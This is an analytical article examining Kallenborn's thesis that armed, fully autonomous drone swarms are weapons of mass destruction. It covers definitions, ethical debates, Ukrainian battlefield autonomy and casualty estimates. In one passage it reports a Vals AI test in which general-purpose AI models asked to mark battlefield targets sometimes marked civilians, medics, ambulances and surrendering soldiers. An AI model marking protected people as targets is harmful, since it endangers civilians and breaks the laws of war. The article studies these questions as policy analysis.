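# Zachary Kallenborn's argument that armed drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction

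## Weapons of mass destruction and drone swarms before 2020

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that share an objective and adjust to one another by exchanging information. In May 2020, the American security analyst Zachary Kallenborn (2020) argued in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* that one kind of swarm is a weapon of mass destruction (WMD), a class that always includes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He called this kind armed, fully autonomous drone swarms (AFADS), meaning swarms that carry weapons, move by themselves and choose their own targets. He reasoned that such a swarm could kill very large numbers of people and could not adequately tell civilians from soldiers. He did not regard other drone swarms as WMD.

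Kallenborn was then a senior consultant at ABS Group, a risk-management company, and specialised in uncrewed systems and in WMD terrorism and warfare. He wrote the study for the Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies at the US Air Force's Air University, which published it with a notice that the views were not official policy. By February 2021, when he gave a talk on the thesis, he was also affiliated with START, a research consortium on terrorism.

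The label has legal consequences. The Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty both restrict where states may place "weapons of mass destruction", but neither defines the phrase, so whether they cover a new weapon depends on what the phrase means. There has never been agreement on its meaning.

### What counts as a weapon of mass destruction

The closest thing to an authoritative definition of a weapon of mass destruction (WMD) comes from the United Nations. It covers atomic explosives, weapons made from radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and "any weapons developed in the future which have ..." to the atomic bomb or the others on the list. The last clause leaves the category open to new weapons. Anyone who argues that a drone swarm is a WMD must either show that it meets this clause or use a different definition.

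Kallenborn attributes this wording to the General Assembly in 1946, but the date appears to be wrong. The Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, called for the elimination of atomic weapons and of other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction", but did not define them. The definition came from the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments in August 1948. The Assembly took it up in a 1977 resolution with a small change. As quoted by Viveros Álvarez in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the resolution refers to future weapons which "might have" comparable characteristics. Kallenborn's quotation lacks the "might" and so follows the 1948 text. His argument does not depend on the date, but the correct date shows that the clause on future weapons came from a body that was set up to deal with conventional arms and needed to know which weapons fell outside its remit.

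Governments have not kept to the UN wording. Carus (2012) surveyed definitions for the US National Defense University in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"*. He found dozens with some official or semi-official standing, and the Department of Defense had adopted several that contradicted one another. Kallenborn takes from Carus a count of 20 definitions used by the US government alone and the six categories they fall into. He reduces the six to two classes, definitions based on the type of weapon and definitions based on its effect.

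| What the definition covers | Basis |
|---|---|
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Type |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Type |
| CBRN weapons and high explosives | Type |
| CBRN weapons that cause massive destruction or kill large numbers of people | Type and effect |
| Any weapons that cause massive destruction or kill large numbers of people, whether CBRN or not | Effect |
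| Weapons of mass destruction or mass disruption, possibly including cyberattacks | Effect |

He finds both classes of definition inadequate. A definition by type is easy to apply because one only has to check a list, but the list includes no reasons for its contents. Some lists include high explosives and others do not, and there is no way to tell from the lists themselves which is right. Nor can such a list be used to decide whether drone swarms should be added, because it identifies no property that a new weapon would have to share with those already on it.

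A definition by effect does supply such a property, but it is too broad. It would include the airliners that hijackers flew into buildings on 11 September 2001, because they killed thousands of people, and few people want the term to cover passenger aircraft. It might also include any chemical plant whose tanks a saboteur could rupture.

Carus preferred the UN definition, which combines a list with a test of effect. Kallenborn rejects that too. He points out that chemical and biological weapons vary enormously in their effects, and that some have been used mainly to murder individuals. The Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov died in London from a single pellet of the toxin ricin. If a weapon only has to be "comparable in destructive effect" to that, then a handgun qualifies and the term is useless.

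This objection is weaker than the other two. It depends on reading the clause against the least destructive use of any listed weapon, but the drafters put the atomic bomb first and presumably had large-scale use in mind. If the clause refers to large-scale use, it excludes handguns. It still doesn't specify how much destruction is enough, or whether destruction is the only thing that matters. Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer who shares Kallenborn's alarm about swarms, likewise complains that the definition does not explain what separates WMD from conventional arms. Kallenborn stops looking for a definition and asks why governments set these weapons apart, which gives him three tests to apply to swarms.

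### What counts as a drone swarm

Kallenborn uses "drone" broadly, for any uncrewed platform on land, at sea, in the air or in space. He defines a swarm as drones that share an objective and autonomously alter their behaviour based on communication with one another. The definition does not depend on size or spacing, so four boats can form a swarm, and the members may be miles apart.

The drones in a swarm need not be alike. Some might carry sensors to find targets, others might carry weapons or relay signals, and a few might be dummies that draw the defender's fire. They can divide the work this way because they communicate. A sensor drone that detects an air defence, for example, can pass on the defence's position so that the others can steer around it or attack it. Communication also allows self-healing, in which the swarm rearranges itself after losing some drones. When Kallenborn wrote,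 most swarms were groups of small, short-range surveillance drones, and he knew of no case of anyone using a true swarm against soldiers or civilians.

Kallenborn distinguishes swarms from what he calls drones en masse, which are many drones used together without communicating autonomously with each other. People coordinate these drones by steering them in real time or programming them in advance. Swarms and drones en masse can look identical from the ground, and two events of the period show how easily an observer could confuse them.

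The first took place over China Lake, California, on 26 October 2016. Three F/A-18 Super Hornet fighters released 103 Perdix drones, each with a wingspan of less than a foot, from their flare dispensers. (Kallenborn dates the test to January 2017, when the Pentagon announced it.) According to the Department of Defense, the drones made decisions collectively, adapted their formation in flight, and repaired it when it changed. William Roper, who directed the office responsible, said they were "not pre-programmed synchronized individuals". Every drone communicated with every other and the group had no leader, but a human controller set the objectives. The drones carried no weapons, and Popular Science's *The Pentagon's new drone swarm heralds a future of autonomous war machines* judged that they were autonomous only in where they flew.

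The second was the light show for the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Intel (2018) reported that 1,218 of its drones flew at once, a world record, and formed shapes such as the Olympic rings. Designers composed the animations beforehand, and one pilot controlled the whole fleet. The drones did not communicate with one another, so they were not a swarm, even though there were nearly twelve times as many as in the Perdix test.

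Kallenborn is somewhat inconsistent about the light show. In the body of his study, he offers it as an example of the complex behaviour that connected drones can achieve, but he concedes in an endnote that the drones were preprogrammed and "not true drone swarms". In a shorter essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, he defines a swarm more loosely, as multiple drones collaborating towards shared objectives. There he cites the growth of Intel's displays, from 100 drones to 2,018 in about two years, to illustrate how easily swarms can grow. The displays are poor evidence for that because, according to the study, the main limit on a swarm's size is the difficulty of managing the information that passes between its members, which a preprogrammed show avoids.

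Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, agrees about the Olympics but holds that the developers of Perdix and of its Chinese, Russian and British counterparts had not yet produced fully fledged swarms. She calls the best demonstrations up to that time "proto-swarms", though she admits that the line between a true swarm and a large number of busy drones is not always clear. Perdix does count as a swarm under Kallenborn's definition, which requires only a shared objective and communication that changes behaviour. They disagree about how much drones must adapt to their surroundings to be called a swarm.

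The distinction between swarms and massed drones matters for three practical reasons. First, massed drones depend on human attention, which limits what they can do. One person can still fly many of them, as Intel's pilot did, if the drones never have to react to anything. Second, a defender can break up a swarm by jamming the links between its drones. Massed drones have no such links, though they may still depend on a connection to an operator. Third, massed drones are far easier to obtain. Anyone with enough money can buy commercial drones and launch them together, but making them coordinate by themselves is a serious engineering problem, especially for a group without state backing.

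Swarming is also a tactic much older than drones. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, who studied it for the RAND Corporation in 2000, described it as a deliberate, coordinated way of striking a point from all directions, both from close in and from a distance. Their examples include the Mongol horse archers of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. A drone swarm is well suited to such attacks, but it is a swarm because of how it is built, even when it is used for something else, such as searching the sea for submarines.

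The last term, "fully autonomous", is Kallenborn's description of a weapon that both moves itself and selects its own targets. In his account, South Korea's SGR-A1 gun turret, stationed on the border with the North, selects its own targets but cannot move itself. Perdix moved itself but attacked nothing. Neither is fully autonomous, and a swarm need not be either, since its drones could coordinate their flight but wait for a person to approve each shot. Kallenborn's claim about WMD applies only to armed swarms with both kinds of autonomy.

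### Slaughterbots and the 2018 article

The short film *Slaughterbots*, released in November 2017, brought the idea that such weapons might amount to WMD to a wide public. It runs for less than eight minutes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had been campaigning against autonomous weapons since 2013, initiated the film, and the Future of Life Institute paid for it. Russell showed it in Geneva at a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss such arms. In the film, a company's chief executive presents a drone that fits in his hand and carries face recognition and an explosive charge. He claims that $25 million worth of them could wipe out half a city. Swarms of the drones then kill activists and politicians. The drones were computer-generated. By the end of 2018 the film had more than 70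 million views.

Russell explained his purpose in an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A senior Pentagon official had earnestly assured him that there was no danger of autonomous weapons taking over the world like the machines in the *Terminator* films. Russell was instead worried that autonomous weapons automatically become WMD, he said, "because you can launch as many as you want".

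Russell reasoned that someone who wants to use a few dozen armed drones may as well hire pilots, who for the time being will do the job better, but someone who wants to use tens of thousands cannot find enough pilots and has to leave the decisions to software. The number of attacks then no longer depends on the number of people available to carry them out. He compared this to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees and buys more hardware when it needs to do more. He said the WMD characteristic "doesn't apply so much" to submarine warfare or combat between aircraft, and that a treaty might allow autonomy there while banning weapons aimed at people.

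Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, quickly published a critique of the film. Russell and three colleagues answered it point by point, and Scharre replied in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018).

Russell's remark is broader than the thesis Kallenborn later drew from it. Ten thousand autonomous drones that did not communicate with one another would fit Russell's description but would not be a swarm. Kallenborn addresses this in a note, suggesting that so many drones would probably need to communicate to avoid accidents and reach a common goal. He also accepts that any lethal autonomous weapon capable of causing mass casualties might qualify as a WMD, even outside a swarm. Communication is thus a practical condition for the harm he has in mind, but it does little to explain why that harm should count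 as mass destruction.

Before 2020, scholars had written about drone swarms in connection with WMD but had not examined whether swarms are themselves WMD. In 2015 Jeremy Straub analyzed scenarios in which states threaten each other with swarms that no one can recall, a situation resembling mutual nuclear deterrence. According to Kallenborn, Straub did not ask what makes a weapon a WMD. In 2018 Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek, a nonproliferation specialist at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, published "Swarming Destruction" in the *Nonproliferation Review*. The article examines whether drone swarms would help those who might use CBRN weapons or those who try to find, stop and respond to them.

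The two authors summarised their answer in *Drones of Mass Destruction*, published in War on the Rocks. They thought swarms could help both attackers and defenders. They expected attackers to gain more in the case of chemical and biological weapons, and feared that this would weaken the norms against such weapons. They were less sure about nuclear weapons, but thought that improvements in defence would probably matter more, because the weapons are already so destructive that better delivery changes little. Throughout, they used "weapon of mass destruction" for the nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, and treated the swarm as a means of carrying or countering it.

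Kallenborn later wrote that the 2018 article had devoted "no analysis" to the separate question of whether a swarm armed only with ordinary explosives could itself be a WMD. He took up that question in his 2020 study. He opens with *Slaughterbots*, quotes Russell's remark and asks whether Russell was right. He thanks both Russell and Bleek, among others, for their comments.

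## The 2020 study: why some swarms would qualify

Governments already treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a separate category. The United States has a military agency and a civilian office for countering them, and after the Cold War it ran a programme to keep such Soviet weapons, and related materials and knowledge, from spreading. Kallenborn infers that these weapons must differ from others in ways that matter. He names three differences: the amount of harm they do, their moral status, and the way they injure people. He then asks whether drone swarms differ from ordinary weapons in the same ways.

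### The three tests

Harm is the easiest test for a swarm to pass. Chemical weapons caused more than 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, including about 90,000 deaths. Kallenborn argues that a swarm can reach any threshold of harm because its owner can keep adding drones. He accepts that swarms are less lethal than traditional WMD, and that a swarm with one lightly armed drone would reach no threshold. He doesn't think this disqualifies swarms as a category, since almost any WMD can also come in trivial amounts. That is a fair reply, but it weakens his objection to the UN definition, which relied on small uses of this kind.

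The moral test is mainly discrimination, the ability to tell lawful targets from civilians and from soldiers no longer fighting. The laws of war require attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Users of WMD cannot do this well, because wind carries gas and germs to unintended victims and a nuclear blast is too large to confine. Kallenborn cites the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who wrote of Dresden and Tokyo that conventional bombing "need not be as indiscriminate as this", whereas indiscriminate killing seems to be part of the idea of a WMD. By this standard, most swarms are ordinary weapons. If people choose the targets, a swarm is morally no different from a long-range missile. Only AFADS resemble WMD morally, because no person checks the target and the software cannot do so adequately.

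No swarm passes the test of method. Biological weapons work through disease, chemical weapons through asphyxiation, burns or damage to the nervous system, and nuclear weapons partly through radiation. These effects can outlast the attack, and they call for special defences such as respirators, vaccines and radiation detectors. A swarm armed with bombs and bullets kills by conventional means, and if a swarm carries a chemical agent, the WMD is the agent rather than the swarm.

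Kallenborn never states how many tests a weapon must meet. He cannot require all three, because AFADS fail the test of method. Mass harm alone cannot be enough, because he holds that swarms without full autonomy are not WMD. A failure to discriminate cannot be enough either, or a single landmine would qualify. In practice he treats mass harm and poor discrimination together as enough. His Modern War Institute essay leaves out the test of method, and *In Defense of 'WMD'* (Kallenborn, July 2020) refers to just "two properties".

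The rule is reasonable, but Kallenborn does not argue for it, and the test he discards explains much of what governments do about WMD. He partly concedes this when he says that organisations concerned with protective gear have no reason to deal with AFADS.

### Why large swarms tend towards full autonomy

The two remaining tests both depend on size, because a swarm has to be large to do mass harm and becomes harder for people to control as it grows. Even operators who only approve attacks must follow reports from many sensors and keep track of every armed drone. Mixed swarms are harder still to control, because one drone may have to find a target for another to strike. Adding operators would help, but it would cancel the savings that make swarms attractive, and Russell's point about the shortage of pilots applies to operators too. Kallenborn notes that about a third of the US Air Force drone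 operators in a 2017 RAND focus-group study, who were not flying swarms, showed signs of burnout.

Full autonomy also has advantages that don't depend on the swarm's size. A remote operator has to receive data, interpret it, decide and send back a command, and in that time the enemy can move or shoot first. An operator can also fall ill or die, which disables a swarm that depends on one. A fully autonomous swarm could spread out around a city to defend it, gather to strike, and scatter again, with no fixed base for an enemy to destroy.

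The 2020 study mentions only briefly that enemies will attack the link between operator and drone, but in Ukraine such attacks have become a leading reason for autonomy. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes constant jamming across the country, which a weapon that finds its own targets can in theory ignore. By July 2026, according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), autonomous attack drones were regularly hitting Russian supply lines. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such incentives will replace human targeting completely. But jamming can also cut the links between drones, so it favours machines that choose targets alone and never communicate, and may not favour swarms.

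Kallenborn weighs all this against the fear of losing control. A coding error could turn a swarm on its own side, or send it into a neutral country and bring a new enemy into the war. Attackers could also introduce errors through the network, and both deliberate and accidental errors are hard to find in complex software. Military culture may also be an obstacle. The US Air Force prefers to call its drones "remotely piloted", which Kallenborn attributes to the standing of pilots in that service. Defense Department policy also requires appropriate human judgment over attacks on people.

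In the study, he concludes that the emergence of AFADS is "plausible". In the Modern War Institute essay, he goes further and says one should assume that some states will build them, because some governments have never worried much about civilian deaths.

The argument from size shows that people cannot approve every shot fired by 10,000 drones, but it leaves open whether they could limit the swarm beforehand to a certain place, time and type of target. Such limits can protect civilians even when the software is poor.

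### What a swarm would have to recognise

Kallenborn's simplest example is a figure in a field holding something long. The software must decide whether the object is a rifle or a rake, perhaps through rain or in shadow. Even a person with a rifle may be a farmer. A soldier may be protected because he is sick or wounded, though a wounded soldier who is still pointing his weapon may be a lawful target. Guerrillas make the decision harder because they wear nothing that clearly identifies them. In the Modern War Institute essay, he suggests that reliably telling lawful targets from protected people may need near-human artificial intelligence, which he thought unlikely soon, "if ever".

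A weapon that is bad at telling civilians from combatants can still be safe if it stays where there are few civilians. The SGR-A1 turret, for example, is fixed in place in Korea's demilitarised zone. Kallenborn imagines a similar turret on the Antarctic sea ice, which would threaten almost nobody unless it had wheels and moved into a research station. Self-movement therefore matters to his category. He also grants that telling military targets from civilian ones is easier at sea, where there are no trees or buildings to hide a ship and warships look unlike merchant vessels, but he still considers it a major challenge.

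### Sharkey and Arkin

Kallenborn relies on two roboticists who disagree about whether machines will ever be able to distinguish civilians from combatants. One of them, Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, called for a ban on autonomous targeting. Sharkey (2012) argued in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that robots lack three things. Their sensors can detect a human being but reveal little else about the person. The law defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, so programmers have no definition they can turn into code. Robots also lack the common sense and battlefield awareness that soldiers use to interpret what they see. His example is the Israeli Harpy, a munition that loiters until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. It cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school.

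Kallenborn quotes Sharkey's remark that "limited sensory and visual discrimination" might come in narrow circumstances within fifty years. In the next sentence of his article, Sharkey writes that human-level discrimination "may be computationally intractable". His fifty-year estimate therefore applied only to limited discrimination, and he gave no date for human-level discrimination.

Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech believes that robots could eventually spare more civilians than soldiers do. He set out his reasons in a 2009 book and restated them in a later essay. He explains in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure. It may have better sensors than a person, and it has no fear or anger. It need not share the human tendency to fit new information to existing beliefs, which he says contributed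 to the US warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It can combine information from more sources faster than a person can, and if it worked alongside human soldiers, it could report their crimes.

Kallenborn answers some of these points. He says that freedom from emotion and bias is useful only to a machine that can judge nearly as well as a person, and none could. He also says that reporting crimes is a job for robots in human teams, so it is irrelevant to robots fighting alone. Both replies are sound. His third reply is that robots are valuable equipment, so their owners will not let them be much more cautious than soldiers. This argument is weaker, at least for swarms, because elsewhere in the study he calls a swarm's drones "readily disposable".

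There is little dispute about the near term. Arkin thought that robots could outperform soldiers under narrow conditions, "but not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards. Sharkey objected that Arkin's software for governing a robot's conduct depended on information from other systems that had not yet been built.

Arkin and Sharkey disagree partly because they apply different standards. Arkin asks whether a machine would break the laws of war less often than soldiers, who break them regularly, while Sharkey asks whether it can apply the law as a competent soldier would. Kallenborn requires "adequate" discrimination but doesn't specify a level, so it is unclear whether a machine that makes serious mistakes, but fewer than an army does, would pass his test.

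### Autonomous targeting in 2025 and 2026

Targeting software has improved greatly since 2020. Kateryna Bondar's report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes Ukrainian software that recognises targets and steers a drone through the last part of its approach. Such systems often need only one or two drones per target, down from eight or nine, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025). That figure measures how often drones reach what they are aimed at, and the same reliability would apply if the software mistook an ambulance for a target.

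The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports another CSIS finding, that people in Ukrainian forces still make the attack decisions and can override the software. However, in Martyshchenko's *Found, Hit, Now Without an Operator*, a Ukrainian-language report for Radio Svoboda, one speaker praises software that marks a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it at all. A pilot who can't see the target can still approve the attack but has little basis for refusing it.

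On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with an experimental targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. These were the first civilian deaths Ukraine had documented from such a weapon, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which cited the New York Times. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reported that investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage with its object-recognition code unencrypted. They found no antenna. According to Staples's *The AI drone that killed on its own* (2026), the software had learned to identify propane tanks and selected them by itself, but the drone missed, hit a wall and killed people sheltering nearby.

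The strike involved only one drone, but it shows that a cheap drone can now select a target without a link to an operator. It is weaker evidence that drones identify targets poorly, because this one seems to have found the right kind of object and then flown badly. People had sent it to a petrol station in a city, and better software would not have corrected that choice.

A test by the company Vals AI bears more directly on discrimination. Its researchers showed 14 general-purpose AI models a simulated battlefield in eastern Ukraine and asked them to mark military targets. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that leading models sometimes marked civilians, medics, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the models would refuse, and none was built for targeting, so the result gives no error rate for military software.

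Such a rate is the evidence Kallenborn's argument most needs. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that models remain brittle and that their weaknesses "are rarely tested where they have the highest consequences". A model may do well on a fixed benchmark but much worse when hurried staff must process thousands of its outputs. Sharkey's problem of definition also remains. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) points out that machine learning can improve targeting only if someone first sorts possible targets into categories. Software can learn from pictures what a tank looks like, but being a civilian is a legal status, which may not be visible.

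### Errors that spread

Kallenborn later added an argument specific to swarms. In July 2020 he described a drone that misidentifies civilian vehicles as military transports and signals the rest of the swarm to attack them. In an April 2021 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he introduced "emergent error", in which inaccurate information from many drones combines into a collective mistake. He also said that even a 0.1 percent risk of hitting the wrong target would be substantial across thousands of drones.

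Suppose that 10,000 drones attack one target each and that each has a hypothetical 0.1 percent chance of choosing the wrong target, independently of the others. The expected number of wrong attacks is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The chance that every drone chooses correctly is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045 percent, so at least one mistake is practically certain.

This assumes that the errors are independent, which isn't true of drones that share information. Suppose instead that each group of 100 drones, or the whole swarm, acts on one shared identification, which still has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong.

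| Who shares an identification | Expected wrong attacks | Chance of any wrong attack | Wrong attacks from one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 99.995% | 1 |
| Groups of 100 drones | 10 | 9.5% | 100 |
| The whole swarm | 10 | 0.1% | 10,000 |

The average stays the same, but the worst case grows a thousandfold or more. A commander might use the fully linked swarm hundreds of times without trouble and then see it attack 10,000 wrong targets at once. Kallenborn's convoy is worse than anything in the table because, if every drone acts on any report from any other, a false report from any of the 10,000 drones can misdirect the whole swarm.

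Communication between drones can also reduce error, which Kallenborn does not discuss. If three drones identified each target independently and the majority decided, the expected number of wrong attacks would fall from 10 to about 0.03. But drones that run the same software and look through the same smoke will tend to make the same mistakes, and voting would prevent few of those. Whether a swarm is more dangerous than separate autonomous drones depends on how its designers handle these shared errors.

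The 0.1 percent example also poses a problem for his thesis, because a force that chose correctly in 9,990 attacks out of 10,000 would be hard to call indiscriminate. The example shows that an accurate weapon can still kill civilians when used on a vast scale, which is true of many conventional weapons.

### Difficulties with the category

Ten thousand preprogrammed drones could drop as many bombs on a city as an AFADS of the same size, but Kallenborn would not count them as a WMD. His best defence is Coady's distinction. With preprogrammed drones, a person picked the coordinates and could have picked others, so the way people used the weapon is to blame for the slaughter, as it was at Dresden. An AFADS, however, may kill civilians even when its users want to spare them.

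The test of harm also depends on whether one counts weapons singly or as a group. Ten thousand rifles can kill a great many people, but nobody calls the rifle a WMD, because people count rifles one at a time. In the Modern War Institute essay, Kallenborn replies that swarms have few limits on their growth, but an army can also buy more shells. A better reply is that the drones in a swarm pursue one objective and adjust to one another, so they have some claim to count as a single weapon. Full autonomy strengthens that claim because one person could release an AFADS, whereas firing ten thousand rifles takes ten thousand people.

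Some weapons seem out of place in this category. AviationPros' *U.S. Army's New Drone Swarm May Be a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, relaying a Forbes article of June 2020, noted that the Army was developing a lethal anti-tank swarm that fitted Kallenborn's description. He could answer that a nuclear weapon meant for tanks is still a WMD, but the comparison works only if the swarm would endanger civilians as unavoidably as a nuclear blast does. That seems less likely when the targets are tanks, which are far easier to recognise than soldiers.

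He is also inconsistent about how long AFADS will remain indiscriminate. In the body of the study, he says they are indiscriminate "in the near term" and that future technology may change that. In the conclusion, he says they are likely to be "inherently indiscriminate for the foreseeable future". In the Modern War Institute essay, he calls them "inherently unable" to tell soldiers from civilians, with no time limit. The abstract of his later book chapter, *Swarming Drones*, calls drone swarms in general "new weapons of mass destruction".

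The study's evidence supports only its cautious wording. Oddly, that wording implies that a swarm could stop being a WMD after a software update, even with the same drones and bombs. Nerve gas is different, because no update can stop the wind from carrying it. Kallenborn could reply that states should classify weapons by their current capabilities and revise the list later. He could add that an owner who installs careful targeting software can also remove it, so some danger would remain.

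Better target recognition might even make some atrocities easier. Kallenborn fears that a genocidal government could use swarms to pick out an ethnic group by its appearance. Such a swarm would be highly selective, and it would be strange if its accuracy kept it from counting as a weapon of mass destruction. Defining discrimination by the law, which requires attackers to spare civilians whatever group they belong to, avoids this result. His 2021 wording, "a lack of control to ensure the weapons do not harm civilians", fits this case better than the earlier description of an inability to tell targets apart.

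It also includes weapons he wants to exclude, because human control does not ensure that civilians are safe. Nearly four years into the war in Ukraine, the Institute for the Study of War found that Russian forces were using uncrewed systems disproportionately to harm civilians, although both sides had roughly equal numbers of them. Mass killing does not require good targeting software either. Choussat (2026) argues that drones will be able to threaten civilians indiscriminately well before they can pick out hardened targets on a battlefield, since an attacker who doesn't care whom he kills doesn't need to identify who is armed.

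## How many people a swarm could kill: estimates and wartime evidence since 2020

Kallenborn's 2020 study contains no estimate of deaths. He wrote only that 10,000 drones, each with large bombs and missiles, would meet "virtually any threshold" for mass casualties. That is hard to dispute, because almost anything that carries large bombs would meet the threshold in those numbers.

In July 2020, in War on the Rocks, Kallenborn described a much smaller force of 1,000 drones, each carrying as much explosive as an M67 hand grenade. He called this baseline a heuristic and said a less arbitrary threshold would need more modelling.

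The best-known figure comes from Kallenborn's Bulletin essay of April 2021. He wrote that a swarm "would only need 39,000 armed drones" to match the harm done at Nagasaki, and perhaps fewer if each could harm several people. He added that most swarms would do far less harm. He did not explain the number, but it equals the low end of the range he gave for deaths at Nagasaki in the 2020 study, 39,000 to 80,000, so he was probably assuming one death per drone.

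Three quantities determine the toll:

deaths = drones launched × share arriving × deaths per arrival

Kallenborn assumes that every drone gets through and kills one person on average, which gives 39,000 × 1 × 1 = 39,000 deaths. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, reports that in current wars 75 percent of some types of drone never reach their targets. A lower estimate could assume that a quarter of the drones arrive and that one in five of those kills somebody. The first figure comes from the war in Ukraine and elsewhere, but the second is only an illustration.

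| Drones launched | Share arriving | Deaths per arrival | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39,000 | 1 | 1 | 39,000 |
| 39,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 9,750 |
| 39,000 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1,950 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 50 |

An attack that killed 1,950 people would still be terrible, but it would be far less deadly than the bombing of Nagasaki. At those rates, an attacker would need 780,000 armed drones to kill 39,000 people. The small swarm would kill 50, a toll that ordinary bombs have often exceeded. The estimate could also be too low. If each drone that arrived killed three people, 39,000 drones would kill 29,250 even if three-quarters of them were lost.

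### Four jobs for a weapon of mass destruction

Kallenborn also assesses how well swarms could serve four purposes for which states and terrorists have wanted WMD. He judges swarms by their capacity for harm, the defences against them, their stealth, and their persistence, meaning how long they can keep threatening a place.

| Role | What matters most | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Killing large numbers of people | Harm, defences, stealth | Highly effective, especially against unprotected people |
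| Strategic deterrence | All four | Possible, but less reliable than nuclear weapons |
| Assassination | Stealth | Usually poor, and a single drone would do better |
| Denying an area to an enemy | Persistence | Useful in some conditions |

Swarms do best on harm because their effects are immediate, whereas a disease may take days to cause symptoms. Infantry and crowds of civilians are the most exposed, because infantry have few air defences and civilians have practically none. Swarms do worst on stealth because a large one is loud and easy to see, and any drones that fall may reveal who sent them. Persistence depends mainly on batteries, and Kallenborn expects a swarm to last only as long as its shortest-lived drone.

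Kallenborn doubts that swarms would deter an enemy, because defenders can use guns, lasers, microwaves, jamming, false data, nets or swarms of their own. He cites a count by the Drone Center at Bard College of 537 counter-drone systems on the market, whereas people have few ways to protect themselves from a nuclear explosion. A threat deters only if the enemy believes it will work, and an enemy with good defences might not believe that a swarm attack would.

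He is careful not to overrate these defences, some of which were still in development. He cites Loc Pham's model of eight drones attacking an American destroyer, in which about four hit the ship, though electronic jamming would have reduced that number considerably. The model covered drones en masse, and a warship is among the best-defended targets, so a city's defences would probably stop a smaller share.

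Kallenborn's conclusions about mass killing and deterrence are hard to reconcile. Threatening a state's cities is one way to deter it, and he thinks swarms work best against targets like city-dwellers. Both conclusions can be right only if a threatened government has the time and money to protect its cities. By April 2021 he had become more willing to see swarms as a deterrent for states without nuclear weapons, and as a means of assassination. Two drones failed to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in 2018, and Kallenborn suggested that 30 might have succeeded.

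### Scharre and Russell on defences

Scharre was already disputing how many drones would get through in December 2017, when the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published his criticism of the film *Slaughterbots*. He accepted that the technology existed but called four of the film's assumptions "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful": that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as WMD, that no defence against them works, that governments cannot keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can coordinate attacks on a large scale. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes all four in full. Scharre wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and ensnare small drones, and that chicken wire could stop the ones in the film.

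Chicken wire over windows doesn't protect people outdoors. Russell, too, expected defences to appear but doubted they would be enough. He mentions electromagnetic weapons and clouds of defensive drones in Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* He replied, "I feel like we don't want to find out," when asked whether anything would work against swarms of millions.

In interviews with Breaking Defense, Scharre said that a growing threat gives people more reason to invest in countermeasures, while Russell said that a working prototype was already possible and that the remaining barrier was mass production. Since they agreed about what engineers could build, their disagreement was over what governments would do. In his February 2018 reply, quoted by CNAS (2018), Scharre traced such disagreements to politics and institutions as much as to engineering. He expected armed groups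 without state backing to launch larger drone attacks and eventually swarms, but he thought it unlikely that they would reach a scale that made the drones WMD.

In Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Kallenborn expected groups of small quadcopters to spread widely, but he thought swarms of large, advanced vehicles would stay with the stronger militaries. He cited Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, which had perhaps a billion dollars and still failed to make a usable biological weapon. Russell answered that Aum could not buy its germs from a manufacturer, whereas companies were already advertising autonomous weapons. He thought small armed drones would spread as Kalashnikov rifles had, 75 million of which are in private hands.

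Events since then have partly supported both sides. Mass production came quickly. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports Vladimir Putin's statement that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones. But governments built them to fight soldiers and, as Scharre expected, defences improved enough to stop a large share of them.

### Swarms and massed drones in combat

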